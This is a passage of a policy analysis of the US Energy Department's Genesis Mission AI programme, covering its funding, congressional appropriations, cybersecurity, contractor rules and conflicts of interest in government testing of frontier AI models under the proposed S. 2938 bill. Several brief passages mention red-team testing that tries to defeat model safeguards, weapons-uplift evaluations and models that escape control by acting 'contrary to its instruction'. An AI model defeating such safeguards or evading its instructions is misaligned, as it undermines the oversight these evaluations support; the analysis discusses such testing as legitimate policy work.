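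In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The announcement came four weeks before the summit, so the engineers may have relied mainly on tools the weapons laboratories already had. NNSA also says the approach saved time and money, which an auditor could check by comparing Aires Tide with a similar vehicle that engineers designed with conventional methods.

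### What DOE has funded

In March 2026, DOE offered $293 million for research teams. DOE's own *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks. The department selected 278 projects on July 22.

That is impressively quick, although DOE may have gained some of the speed by reviewing proposals less carefully. Lockwood notes that DOE openly advertised for reviewers, and he thinks it had to because so many of the usual ones had applied for money themselves.

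Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects selected for the Genesis Mission, laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The competition therefore tested DOE as a funder more than it tested the contractor-run laboratories. DOE warned that selection did not guarantee funding. The largest project, led by Idaho National Laboratory with $60 million over three years, aims to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run.

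In October DOE added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six small ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). DOE put the total at 297 projects, though the two rounds add up to 296. It had already assigned about $250 million in July, so the two rounds come to more than $400 million, though DOE had offered $293 million in March. DOE may have found more money, or the July figure may have included some of the later awards.

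Most of the projects are small. They receive $500,000 to $750,000 each, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026), and last six to nine months, according to Lockwood. Teams that DOE selected in July are therefore unlikely to finish before early 2027. In the spring, the mission's director, Darío Gil, had told FedScoop that "we're going to show quite a lot of results this year". But the 297 projects have only started, and it is too early to say what they have found.

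DOE's fact sheet also lists the Lux supercomputer as one of the Genesis Mission's first-year milestones, although DOE announced the machine four weeks before the mission existed.

The number of challenges is another worry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the mission, argued in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that 26 were too many and that DOE should concentrate on a handful with measurable goals. It noted that the Manhattan Project had only one challenge. IFP praised the nuclear energy challenge for its checkable targets, which were to halve the time a reactor takes to build and cut operating costs by more than half. DOE then expanded the list to 33.

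IFP foresaw that a short list would favour some laboratories, and that members of Congress from other states might then lose interest in funding the work. Spreading the work across more laboratories helps keep political support, but it can also leave a programme without a clear priority. Indecision about what they wanted has already been expensive for NNSA and EM.

### Commitments from agencies and companies

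*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. According to AIP, the Defense Department said in July that it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal year 2027. The 2027 money, planned for a fiscal year that had not yet begun, accounted for more than a quarter of the $5 billion. NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years.

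A commitment to Genesis also does not mean that the government is spending more on research, because an agency can meet its commitment by counting AI projects it was going to fund anyway. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day of the summit, the senior White House science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

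The Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in contributions from the companies in July, and by November the total was $2.5 billion. That total includes computing time, access to AI models, cloud services, staff expertise and some direct funding. Google's share in July was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

Such gifts help scientists who would otherwise wait months for a purchase order. But their stated value probably reflects what customers pay, which can be far more than the service costs the company. They also encourage laboratories to build their work around a product that will not always be free. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the mission's partners, so part of DOE's research programme depends on companies whose models NNSA may have to test.

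### What Congress is willing to pay

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that an executive order can assign tasks but cannot supply money or legal powers. Gil told Axios that the mission needs both more research funding and a bipartisan law to outlast the current administration (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission and build supercomputers. Neither chamber agreed. The House committee's bill would not fund the new account, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept. of Energy Funding Bill*. The House Appropriations Committee says the bill would instead give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, with more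 for AI, including Genesis. Wilkinson reported that the Senate's draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices. In late November the department was still running on a stopgap law that held spending at the 2026 level and was due to expire on December 11.

The House committee supports the mission, but AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, noted that the committee asked for more detail on the programme's costs and infrastructure needs. The committee also directed the Office of Science to assess its major projects because of cost growth and delays. AIP reported that the committee requested a separate briefing on how DOE would improve its cost estimates for large scientific projects. The committee evidently doubted the cost estimates of the office through which it proposed to fund more AI work.

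These doubts are reasonable. Congress could approve a fixed sum for small research grants with little risk, but supercomputers and the buildings that hold them can run over budget, as other DOE projects have. It should be harder for DOE to get money for them than for more grants.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

In late 2025, before the Genesis Mission had funded anything, the journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared DOE would create its new AI office from parts of the Office of Science. One longtime observer told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

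The president's 2027 budget request did little to calm Cho's sources. It would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That cut is nearly as large as the new AI office's proposed budget. Some of it may be existing computing work that would have moved to the AI office, which is roughly what the sources feared and what the House bill would prevent.

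The complaint about money that DOE has already spent is stronger. Lockwood writes that the department took the $293 million from the research budgets of its other offices, labelled it Genesis money and made the same offices compete to get it back. DOE had announced a similar package in December 2025, with $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Lockwood found that it included $79 million for a scientific software programme and $16 million for a fusion experiment in San Diego, both much older than the mission.

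Some of the money was new. The 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and NNSA another $115 million. Even if all of it went into these two packages, it would cover only 43 percent of their total. IFP agrees that most of the money came from the department's regular annual budget, including money that had funded other Office of Science work.

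Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "diverting". Most of the Genesis money still goes to research, and in April DOE officials told critics that some of it might return to the affected fields through future awards. But the Biophysical Society reported that some programmes had less for new and renewed grants, and IFP, which wants the mission to succeed, has no reason to invent its criticism. It seems that DOE moved money from other research into AI research, and that some scientists who lost out will not be able to win it back.

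Whether that was a mistake depends on what the AI projects achieve. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of the federal research portfolio and not a substitute for the rest. The episode is mixed evidence about DOE's abilities. The department redirected hundreds of millions of dollars within months, showing the agility its critics say it lacks. But it could do so partly because it drew on existing budgets, which would not cover a large national computing project.

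### The inspector general on AI

In November 2024, a year before the Genesis order, the DOE Office of Inspector General reviewed how the department was governing its own use of AI. The office credited DOE with having a chief AI officer, a council to settle policy disputes, and a playbook that describes more than 100 AI risks and ways to reduce them. But DOE still needed a comprehensive plan for adopting AI, with defined responsibilities across the department. It also had no department-wide catalogue of its data.

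The office wondered whether a decentralised culture that dated back to the Manhattan Project was ready for AI. The answer depends on the task. A few specialists at a weapons laboratory can test a model without a catalogue of all DOE's data, but the Genesis platform needs something like one because it is supposed to combine data from every laboratory. In November 2026 Gil told Wilkinson that preparing the department's data for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

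The inspector general's report also shows the risk of judging programmes by their launch. The inspector general praised FASST, an earlier AI initiative, as a sign that the 17 laboratories were committed to working together, but according to IFP, FASST never got past the planning stage.

The review came too early to cover the Genesis Mission, and the figures on its projects, partners and commitments come from DOE, other agencies and the companies involved. An auditor could already check whether selected teams have received their money, how much of the $2.5 billion in company support anyone has used, and which budgets paid for the awards. The inspector general would be an obvious choice, but that office's staff is shrinking.

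### The security of company partnerships

The inspector general's findings on cybersecurity matter more now that DOE is connecting hundreds of outside institutions to its systems. Auditors tested 101 unclassified systems in fiscal year 2024 and found more than 80 percent of them operating under outdated security requirements, although the current requirements were more than four years old. The previous year, DOE had been unable to fully address 30 percent of the inspector general's 73 earlier recommendations.

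CSIS thinks partnerships with AI companies give spies more places to break in, because data moves among organisations with uneven security. It thinks they also put valuable secrets close together, so a thief looking for an unreleased AI model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

The second danger is that if a foreign intelligence service broke into a shared system to steal a company's model, American officials might mistake the intrusion for an attempt to map nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully. CSIS suggests that this could deter some attackers, who would have more to lose. This protection is risky because it works only if attackers understand how American officials will interpret the intrusion.

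The companies and laboratories can also help protect each other. CSIS describes AI that detects intrusions as they happen and simulations that reveal problems in ageing weapons. It recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who uses shared scientific data and keeping the most sensitive material inside the laboratories. The Genesis order contains similar requirements, including uniform cybersecurity standards and thorough vetting of outside users.

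The platform will make those requirements harder to meet. Its common login relies on each institution to confirm its own users' identities, and 369 institutions now take part in Genesis projects. In the demonstration video, a researcher could pick a model, "generate a key" and begin. CSIS notes that Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen keys of this kind to collect data from cloud accounts. DOE can limit what each key gives access to, and a stolen key to a public climate dataset would matter little. But an AI company deciding whether to put an unreleased model on the platform would want to know how well the least secure of those institutions protects its passwords.

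## What contractors may decide, and conflicts of interest

The people at DOE best able to test an AI model work for contractors. If Congress gave the department power over AI companies, these contractor employees could do most of the work, but federal rules reserve some acts, including decisions that bind a company, for government employees.

Such an act is an *inherently governmental function*, meaning one "so intimately related to the public interest" that a federal employee must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), which sets purchasing policy across the government, reserves a function for federal employees if it uses the government's sovereign powers, as arresting someone does, or if it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action. The second test does not apply if existing policy limits the choice and an official can overrule it. Contractors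 may still give advice, recommend a decision, choose their techniques and decide how often to test something.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* gives examples of work reserved for federal employees and work that contractors may do. Federal employees must decide what regulations contain and how they apply, approve licences and inspections, and control the collection of fines. Contractors may analyse policy options, help develop regulations, provide inspection services and do work that exposes them to companies' confidential information. A contractor can therefore carry out an inspection, but only a federal official can approve it. The 2025 rewrite of the regulation, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps these examples.

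According to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, even employees of laboratories with FFRDC status may not perform inherently governmental functions, but they may do closely associated work under federal supervision. A 2009 law also requires civilian agencies to give special consideration to using their own staff for that work, so DOE would at least have to consider building a federal testing team.

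It can be hard to tell which decisions contractors may make. NNSA and the Office of Science already disagree about whether a laboratory director may approve a construction project's critical decisions. When the government added the definition to its purchasing rules, the Federal Register (1996) called it a policy determination, not a legal one, and the White House budget office can review and change an agency's reading of it. That office could settle DOE's internal dispute, and should do so before Congress gives the department decisions about AI that could cause similar disputes.

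### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require the energy secretary to set up a programme for testing advanced AI within 90 days of enactment. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

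The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Lux, Oak Ridge's new AI supercomputer, would need about 58 days to do that many at its peak speed, and longer in practice because no real training run sustains that speed. The threshold measures computation rather than danger, so a dangerous model could fall below it if it were small and trained on a larger model's answers. The secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

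Developers would have to take part and hand over what the secretary asked for, which could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A large developer might prefer to pay that if it feared a spy would steal its weights.

The tests have no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done terribly in them. The release ban also covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

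Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, nevertheless calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. This is plausible because the secretary could keep asking a company for more material, and the company would be breaking the law until it answered. The post also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

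In September 2026 the two sponsors of S. 2938 pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Wider Senate negotiations on AI safety had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it, which now looks very unlikely. The sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

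### One model, step by step

Suppose the bill were law and a company were about to release a model trained with three times the threshold amount of computing. The bill gives its duties to the secretary and never mentions the laboratories, but DOE's weapons scientists work there, so the department would almost certainly use the laboratories. The table shows how the federal purchasing rules would apply at each stage.

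| Step | Contractor work | Federal work |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Estimate how much computing the training took | Decide that the law applies to the model |
| Materials | List what the testers need, such as the weights | Demand it from the company |
| Test plan | Draft the tests and choose the methods | Approve the plan as DOE's standard |
| Testing | Try to defeat the model's safeguards and record what happens | Supervise the work |
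| Report | Draft the findings and suggest safety measures | Adopt the report as DOE's own |
| Release | Describe what the company supplied | Decide whether the company has complied and may release the model |
| Penalty | Provide technical evidence | Pursue the fine |
| Advice to Congress | Analyse results across many models | Decide what oversight to recommend |

Adopting the report is the step most likely to become a formality. A laboratory's finding that the model gave little help to someone designing a nuclear weapon would depend on which questions the testers tried, how hard they worked to get around the safeguards, and how much help they counted as "little". An official who understood neither weapons physics nor AI could not challenge those choices or tell whether more tests were needed, and could only sign the report or delay it without good reason.

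The bill's definitions would leave a lot to judgement. An "adverse AI incident" can be anything from a loss of control to a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, a subject on which nuclear laboratories have no special knowledge. The bill counts a model as out of control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction", which every chatbot sometimes does. Whoever decides which failures belong in the report would therefore have great influence over what Congress believes about AI.

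The Office of Federal Procurement Policy has said that a contractor should not produce work so close to the agency's final product that it pre-empts the official's decision. To prevent that, an agency needs enough trained staff to "make independent and informed evaluations of the contractor's work". The office also said agencies should consider whether time pressure would limit officials' control. That could easily happen if a company planned to release its AI model in two weeks.

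DOE would start from a weak position because it lost more than a fifth of its federal staff in 2025. A shortage of experts could do even more damage when officials approve the test plan, because a weak plan would make every model look safer and the individual reports would not reveal the mistake.

Deciding on release would be easier, since an official can check whether the weights arrived without technical training. Under S. 2938 the shortage would therefore mainly harm the quality of DOE's advice. It would be far more serious if DOE could stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different Senate draft that would give the government power to do so when a model is unsafe. A company facing such an order would probably sue, and an official who had relied on the laboratory's word would struggle to defend the decision.

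### Rules on conflicts and companies' secrets

A developer that gave its model weights to a laboratory would be handing over what is perhaps its most valuable property. Because FFRDCs have access to such data, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires them to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, to be free from organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.

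An organisational conflict exists when a contractor's other work or interests could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's guide, lists the types that have emerged from case law:

- Unequal access to information: a contractor learns something in one job that helps it in another. A laboratory might examine a company's model and then use the company's methods in a model for a rival.
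- Impaired objectivity: a contractor has to judge something in which it has a stake, such as a model from a company that supplies its computing.
- Biased ground rules: a contractor helps write the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate will enter. Similarly, an AI company that helped a laboratory design the government's safety tests would have a head start on passing them.

A proposed rule would have written these categories into the regulation, but the 2025 rewrite left them out. The Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting staff that a later policy would address the subject. The basic duty to avoid conflicts remains, but the details are unsettled.

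DOE's standard contract clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *48.970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*, lets a laboratory accept work from outside sponsors within limits. The clause also repeats the ban on competing with private firms. The ban should reassure an AI company worried that Livermore will copy its products, but it does not prevent Livermore from being lenient with a company it favors.

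### When the companies are also partners

An AI company may be supplying something that the laboratory examining it needs. This differs from the usual worry about conflicts of interest, which is that a contractor will profit at someone else's expense. OpenAI's models run on a Los Alamos supercomputer, and by November 2026, AI and computing companies had promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in money and services.

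That sum equals about 7 percent of what DOE committed to M&O contracts in fiscal year 2023, and not all of it will go to the laboratories. No laboratory would close if one company withdrew. The pressure is more likely to affect a particular team, which might lose a model halfway through a project or have no money to replace it. Its members could help the company without falsifying anything, by choosing slightly easier tests, softening the description of an awkward result or delaying a report until after the release.

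Career prospects create a similar problem, because a tester may be judging the work of a future employer. No public evidence shows that any laboratory has softened a finding for these reasons, but the findings on nuclear risks are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had.

Partnerships also make testers better at their jobs, because scientists who use a model every day learn where it fails. A laboratory that refused all contact with AI companies would understand their products poorly. Voluntary testing may threaten independence more than the gifts do, because a company that dislikes the results can stop sending its models, which S. 2938 would prohibit.

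Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent AI audits. S. 2938 would make testing mandatory, but the independence of that testing would depend largely on how DOE ran the programme, because the bill requires outside assessments and "blind" evaluations only "to the extent feasible".

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

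Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and regulating it. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who developed reactors, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

In hearings that began in 1972 on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after an accident, engineers from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted some of the evidence behind its safety rules. They had the expertise to judge that evidence, but they depended for funding on the commission, which wanted reactors built.

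Two years later Congress abolished the commission. Licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the laboratories, reactor research and weapons work went to the agency that became part of DOE in 1977.

DOE's position on AI would closely resemble the commissioners' in one respect, because one secretary would be responsible for both promoting the technology and assessing its dangers. The department leads the Genesis Mission and wants AI companies to build data centres on its land, and S. 2938 would have it report on the dangers of those companies' products.

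The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is weaker when it comes to the agency's power and the industry's dependence on it. The commission could refuse a reactor a licence, while S. 2938 would let DOE block a release only if the company failed to cooperate. A biased DOE might therefore mislead Congress, but it could not certify a dangerous model as fit for release. The early nuclear industry also relied on the commission for research and fuel, while AI companies developed without DOE and would continue without it. DOE has less reason to protect any one of them, because a laboratory that loses one company's model can often use another's.

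The remedy would also be harder to copy for AI. In 1974 Congress could move an existing regulatory staff into the new agency. DOE has no comparable federal staff for AI, and the scientists who know how to judge a model's advice on bombs also maintain the country's nuclear weapons. An independent AI agency would either weaken the weapons programme by taking those scientists or depend on DOE for their expertise.

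The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had that kind of dependence on DOE's laboratories, because it started with none of its own and has paid them for research. For nuclear waste, though, the commission set up its own FFRDC in San Antonio in 1987. DOE wanted to bury the waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the commission, which would have had to rule on the application, wanted to avoid needing advice from laboratories working for the applicant. Congress could fund a similar centre for AI, which would suit tests of hacking or loss of control. It would be less useful for tests involving nuclear weapons, because few people outside DOE's laboratories know enough about them.

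### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A laboratory could put its testers in a separate unit that takes no money or free services from AI companies. Idaho National Laboratory already uses separate teams to keep competing reactor developers' designs confidential. Divided loyalties would be harder to prevent than leaks, because both units would answer to the same laboratory director. There may also be too few people who understand both weapons and AI to staff two teams. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on internal separation for 13 years before Congress split it into two agencies.

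Disclosure would be easier. The laboratories must already tell DOE about their affairs, but DOE is a party to the same partnerships, so it would be better to publish what each company gives each laboratory. The public would then know about the gifts but still could not check whether they had influenced a classified test.

Limits on outside interests could help as well. DFARS's *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a Defense Department rule, bars the department from funding one of its FFRDCs if a member of the centre's board also sits on the board of a profit-making defence contractor, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the centre's board. DOE could adopt a similar rule for seats on AI companies' boards. That would address an obvious conflict among board members but not the conflict of a tester who hopes for a job offer, so DOE would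 also need a rule for staff who are negotiating a job with a company whose model they are testing. A long ban on moving to industry would go too far, because it would drive away the people the laboratories most need to hire.

DOE could also have a second laboratory repeat the most important tests without seeing the first one's results. Los Alamos and Livermore have long checked each other's weapons work, so the practice is familiar. But repeating tests takes time, and both laboratories may rely on the same AI company. Hiding the developer's name would not help much if testers could recognize the model by its style.

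The law already requires federal officials to approve the decisions themselves, so the main need is to make that approval a real check. A small permanent team of officials who could read the raw results, rerun a few tests and question the laboratory's methods would probably do more good than another layer of approvals. They would still work for a secretary who promotes AI, so they would need the right to send a written disagreement to Congress. They would also be hard to recruit, because DOE would have to find people with both clearances and AI skills and offer them government salaries.

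## Does the record predict performance on frontier AI?

Most of the evidence about DOE's abilities comes from work that had nothing to do with AI, and people draw opposite conclusions from different parts of it. The sceptical argument runs:

1. DOE has managed large contracts and projects badly for decades.
2. The causes persist.
3. Frontier AI work requires the abilities that DOE lacked.
4. DOE would therefore probably do frontier AI work badly.

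GAO's audits supply most of the evidence for the bad management and its causes. GAO does not claim in them that AI work requires the same abilities, so anyone who cites the audits against a DOE role in AI has to argue that point separately.

### The sceptical argument

The claim that DOE has managed badly is sound if it is limited to NNSA and EM. The best objection to the broader claim is that DOE is not a single manager. GAO removed the Office of Science from its high-risk entry on DOE in 2009 and smaller projects in 2013, so someone could accept every audit of a plutonium plant and still trust Argonne with an AI project. But the three weapons laboratories are still in the entry, and they would do the most sensitive AI tests. NNSA's problems also go well beyond one plant. Apart from the two uranium buildings behind most of the overrun, GAO found seven projects that had gone, or expected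 to go, more than 20 percent over their baselines.

DOE could answer the claim that the causes persist by pointing to improvements that sceptics leave out when they mention only the 1990 listing. In 2015 GAO rated three of its five criteria for leaving the list as "not met". By February 2025 NNSA had met one and partially met the other four, and by December 2025 it had fully addressed 13 of GAO's 21 recommendations on its major projects.

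Still, "partially met" is a modest achievement after 35 years, and the ratings came before DOE lost more than a fifth of its federal staff. GAO often traced the recent overruns to poor project management by contractors, poor work by their suppliers, and rising prices. Federal officials cannot control prices, but they are supposed to notice when a contractor is managing badly, and DOE now has fewer people to do that and requires fewer reviews. The causes have probably eased in some places and worsened in others.

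The claim that AI work needs the same abilities is the easiest to attack. Physicists testing a chatbot do not need concrete or gloveboxes, and they can repeat a bad test the following week, whereas the builders of a plutonium plant have one chance to get the foundations right.

But some of NNSA's failures were not about construction. In 2025 the DOE Office of Inspector General criticised NNSA's handling of a $90 million software system for safety reporting and analysis. NNSA had not chosen indicators to measure the project's success, or set criteria for deciding whether the finished software met its users' needs. A team testing an AI model has to make similar decisions. If it doesn't settle before the test how much help with a weapon would count as dangerous, it can explain away almost any result. The sceptical argument therefore has some force outside construction too, though much less.

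### The favourable argument

The case for DOE starts from the laboratories' achievements:

1. The laboratories have an outstanding record in science and computing.
2. The people and machines behind that record are still there.
3. Frontier AI work requires the same abilities.
4. The laboratories would therefore probably do it well.

Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, says scientists associated with DOE have won 118 Nobel Prizes and calls DOE the executive agency "with the deepest technical competence". Das (2024), in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says ten DOE computers have ranked as the world's most powerful since 1987. A one-page bill summary from the Office of Senator Luján, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence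 (TEST AI) Act*, describes DOE as the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI.

These achievements are real, but DOE's supporters chose which ones to cite. A count of Nobel Prizes leaves out the research that led nowhere and does not show how many prizes the same money would have produced elsewhere. The phrase "associated with" could also cover a university professor who once had a DOE grant.

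Das's examples from AI have a similar weakness. She traces the use of graphics chips (GPUs), on which modern AI depends, to Oak Ridge scientists whose Titan supercomputer began operating in 2012. The same year, researchers at the University of Toronto used two GPUs made for video games to train AlexNet, the image recognition program that set off the current boom in neural networks. Das also says lessons from Frontier helped Microsoft build the computer that trained ChatGPT. But ChatGPT came out only six months after Frontier entered the Top500, so any lessons must have come from Frontier's design, before scientists had used it much.

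Lockwood takes the opposite view, that AI research in the United States advanced "despite, not because of, government investment". That claim is too strong, because DOE money helped Nvidia develop NVLink, a fast connection between processors that first appeared in the Summit supercomputer. Das describes NVLink as one of Nvidia's most valuable products. DOE seems to have contributed a good deal to the hardware behind AI and much less to the models.

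The laboratories' people are a better reason than their machines to expect the record to carry over to frontier AI, because the 2025 cuts fell on federal staff, while the weapons scientists work for contractors. The machines age quickly. Poneman concedes that DOE has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year. Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos, also admit that the weapons laboratories have not effectively warned the country how AI could undermine its defences.

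A good record in physics also does not prove that a laboratory can evaluate a chatbot. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* reports that Rick Stevens, a computing leader at Argonne, linked the two at a Senate hearing in September 2023. He said that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States, far too many for people to check by hand, and that the government would need supercomputers and other AI systems to assess them.

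Only a few of those 1,000 models were at the frontier, so a small team could have concentrated on them. But testing even one model thoroughly takes a lot of work. IFP explains that testers have to try different supporting software to bring out a model's full abilities. They may then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or just tried every possible answer. The laboratories' computers could help with both tasks. Stevens was more cautious about measuring whether a model has good values. He called this a fundamental research problem and said, "We don't know how to do it."

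### Selected cases on both sides

Sceptics tend to cite Hanford and the MOX plant, while admirers cite Frontier and the Nobel Prizes. Neither set is a fair sample, because Congress often sends auditors where it already suspects trouble and laboratories publicise the work that went well.

A count of every case in a category is better evidence. GAO came close to this in its 2026 assessment, which covered all 28 of NNSA's major projects that had reached a certain stage and followed DOE's main project rules. It reported cost results, good and bad, for the 16 with baselines. No evidence this complete supports the favourable argument. Comparable evidence would list every AI model the laboratories had tested, how long each test took, and whether the company changed anything as a result. Much of it would be secret, but DOE could publish the number of models tested and the time each took without revealing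 weapons secrets.

### Which evidence matters for which job

DOE's construction overruns are weak evidence of how well it would test AI models. NNSA's work with Anthropic is much more similar to that task, and it produced something the company could use. The relevant part of the audit record is DOE's habit of accepting contractors' assurances without checking them. After EM's lenient rating at Hanford, GAO recommended that EM define what makes a contractor's assurance system effective and set measurable criteria. An official who approved a laboratory's AI tests on its assurances alone would not really be checking them. On this evidence, DOE is likely to have good testers but supervise them weakly.

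When DOE hosts another organisation's model, security matters more than cost, and overruns hardly matter if a private company pays for the data centre, as at Paducah. The inspector general reported that DOE had no central organisation able to collect and compare data on cyberattacks across its sites as they happened. The department has since launched an Enterprise Cybersecurity Collaboration Office to provide a central view, and planned dashboards for it. The break-in at Y-12 and the copying at Los Alamos are also relevant, although both are old. This evidence is probably biased against DOE, because security failures get publicity that decades of keeping a secret do not.

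The record offers the least guidance on regulating AI developers, because they do not depend on DOE's money as its contractors do. DOE does regulate some private firms through energy efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators, which it sets and enforces, and it has often missed legal deadlines for updating those standards. Its slowness is a warning, but its technical work on appliances reveals little about how it would handle AI, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is the way a meter measures a refrigerator's electricity use.

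Overruns matter most for a large government AI project, which would need the project management skills that NNSA has often lacked. The supercomputers support DOE's case more here than anywhere else, since the department has repeatedly bought huge machines that worked. But they are small by industry standards. Lockwood notes that 50 megawatts sounds like a lot to the government but not to AI companies, and the private campus planned for Paducah would need 1,800 megawatts.

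A project on that scale would also need steady funding. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that it was "a decade-long endeavor" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. DOE's overruns would make that support harder to win, because members of Congress who have seen the cost of a lithium plant quadruple have reason to doubt the department's next estimate.

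Lockwood thinks it is too late for the government to play a significant part in leading AI, but he lists trustworthiness, safety and security as areas where the government has a unique interest. His view fits the evidence fairly well, because the case for DOE is strongest for testing AI and weakest for building it.

### How much should overruns change someone's mind?

A short calculation can help here. All the numbers in it are illustrative, and none is an estimate of DOE's actual ability.

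Start at even odds that an agency is capable of running a large AI project. Suppose that 60 percent of capable agencies with DOE's kind of work would have overruns like DOE's, because nuclear plants are hard for anyone, and that 90 percent of incapable ones would. Out of 200 such agencies, 100 are capable and 60 of those have overruns. The other 100 are incapable and 90 of those have overruns. So 60 of the 150 agencies with overruns are capable, or 40 percent. As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

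P(capable | overruns) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4

The overruns lower the chance that the department is capable from 50 percent to 40 percent, a smaller drop than many people would expect. The size of the drop depends on how much more common overruns are among incapable agencies than among capable ones. The table shows the results under other assumptions, all starting from 50 percent.

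| Judgement | Overruns if capable | Overruns if incapable | Chance of capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI project | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Large AI project, if capable agencies rarely overrun | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Small testing team | 85% | 90% | 49% |

DOE has had many overruns, which together should count as stronger evidence against its capability than one would, but they are not independent. NNSA's projects share contractors, suppliers and a shortage of engineers, and two of the worst are parts of the same uranium plant. If ten overruns were independent, with the same 60 and 90 percent figures for each, the chance that DOE is capable would fall below 2 percent. Ten related overruns should lower it much less, though nobody has the data to say exactly how much.

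Overruns barely change the estimate of whether a testing team is capable, because good testers could easily work for a department that is bad at building things. Direct evidence changes the estimate more. If a capable team would produce something as useful as the indicators NNSA produced for Anthropic half the time, and an incapable team would do so 20 percent of the time, those indicators would raise the chance that the team is capable from 49 percent to about 70 percent.

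That may be too generous. The public heard about the classifier because it worked, and if unsuccessful collaborations stay secret, even a poor team might have one good result to show. Raising the 20 percent to 40 to allow for this lowers the answer to about 54 percent. One success is encouraging, but a full list of tests would be much stronger evidence.

### Compared with whom?

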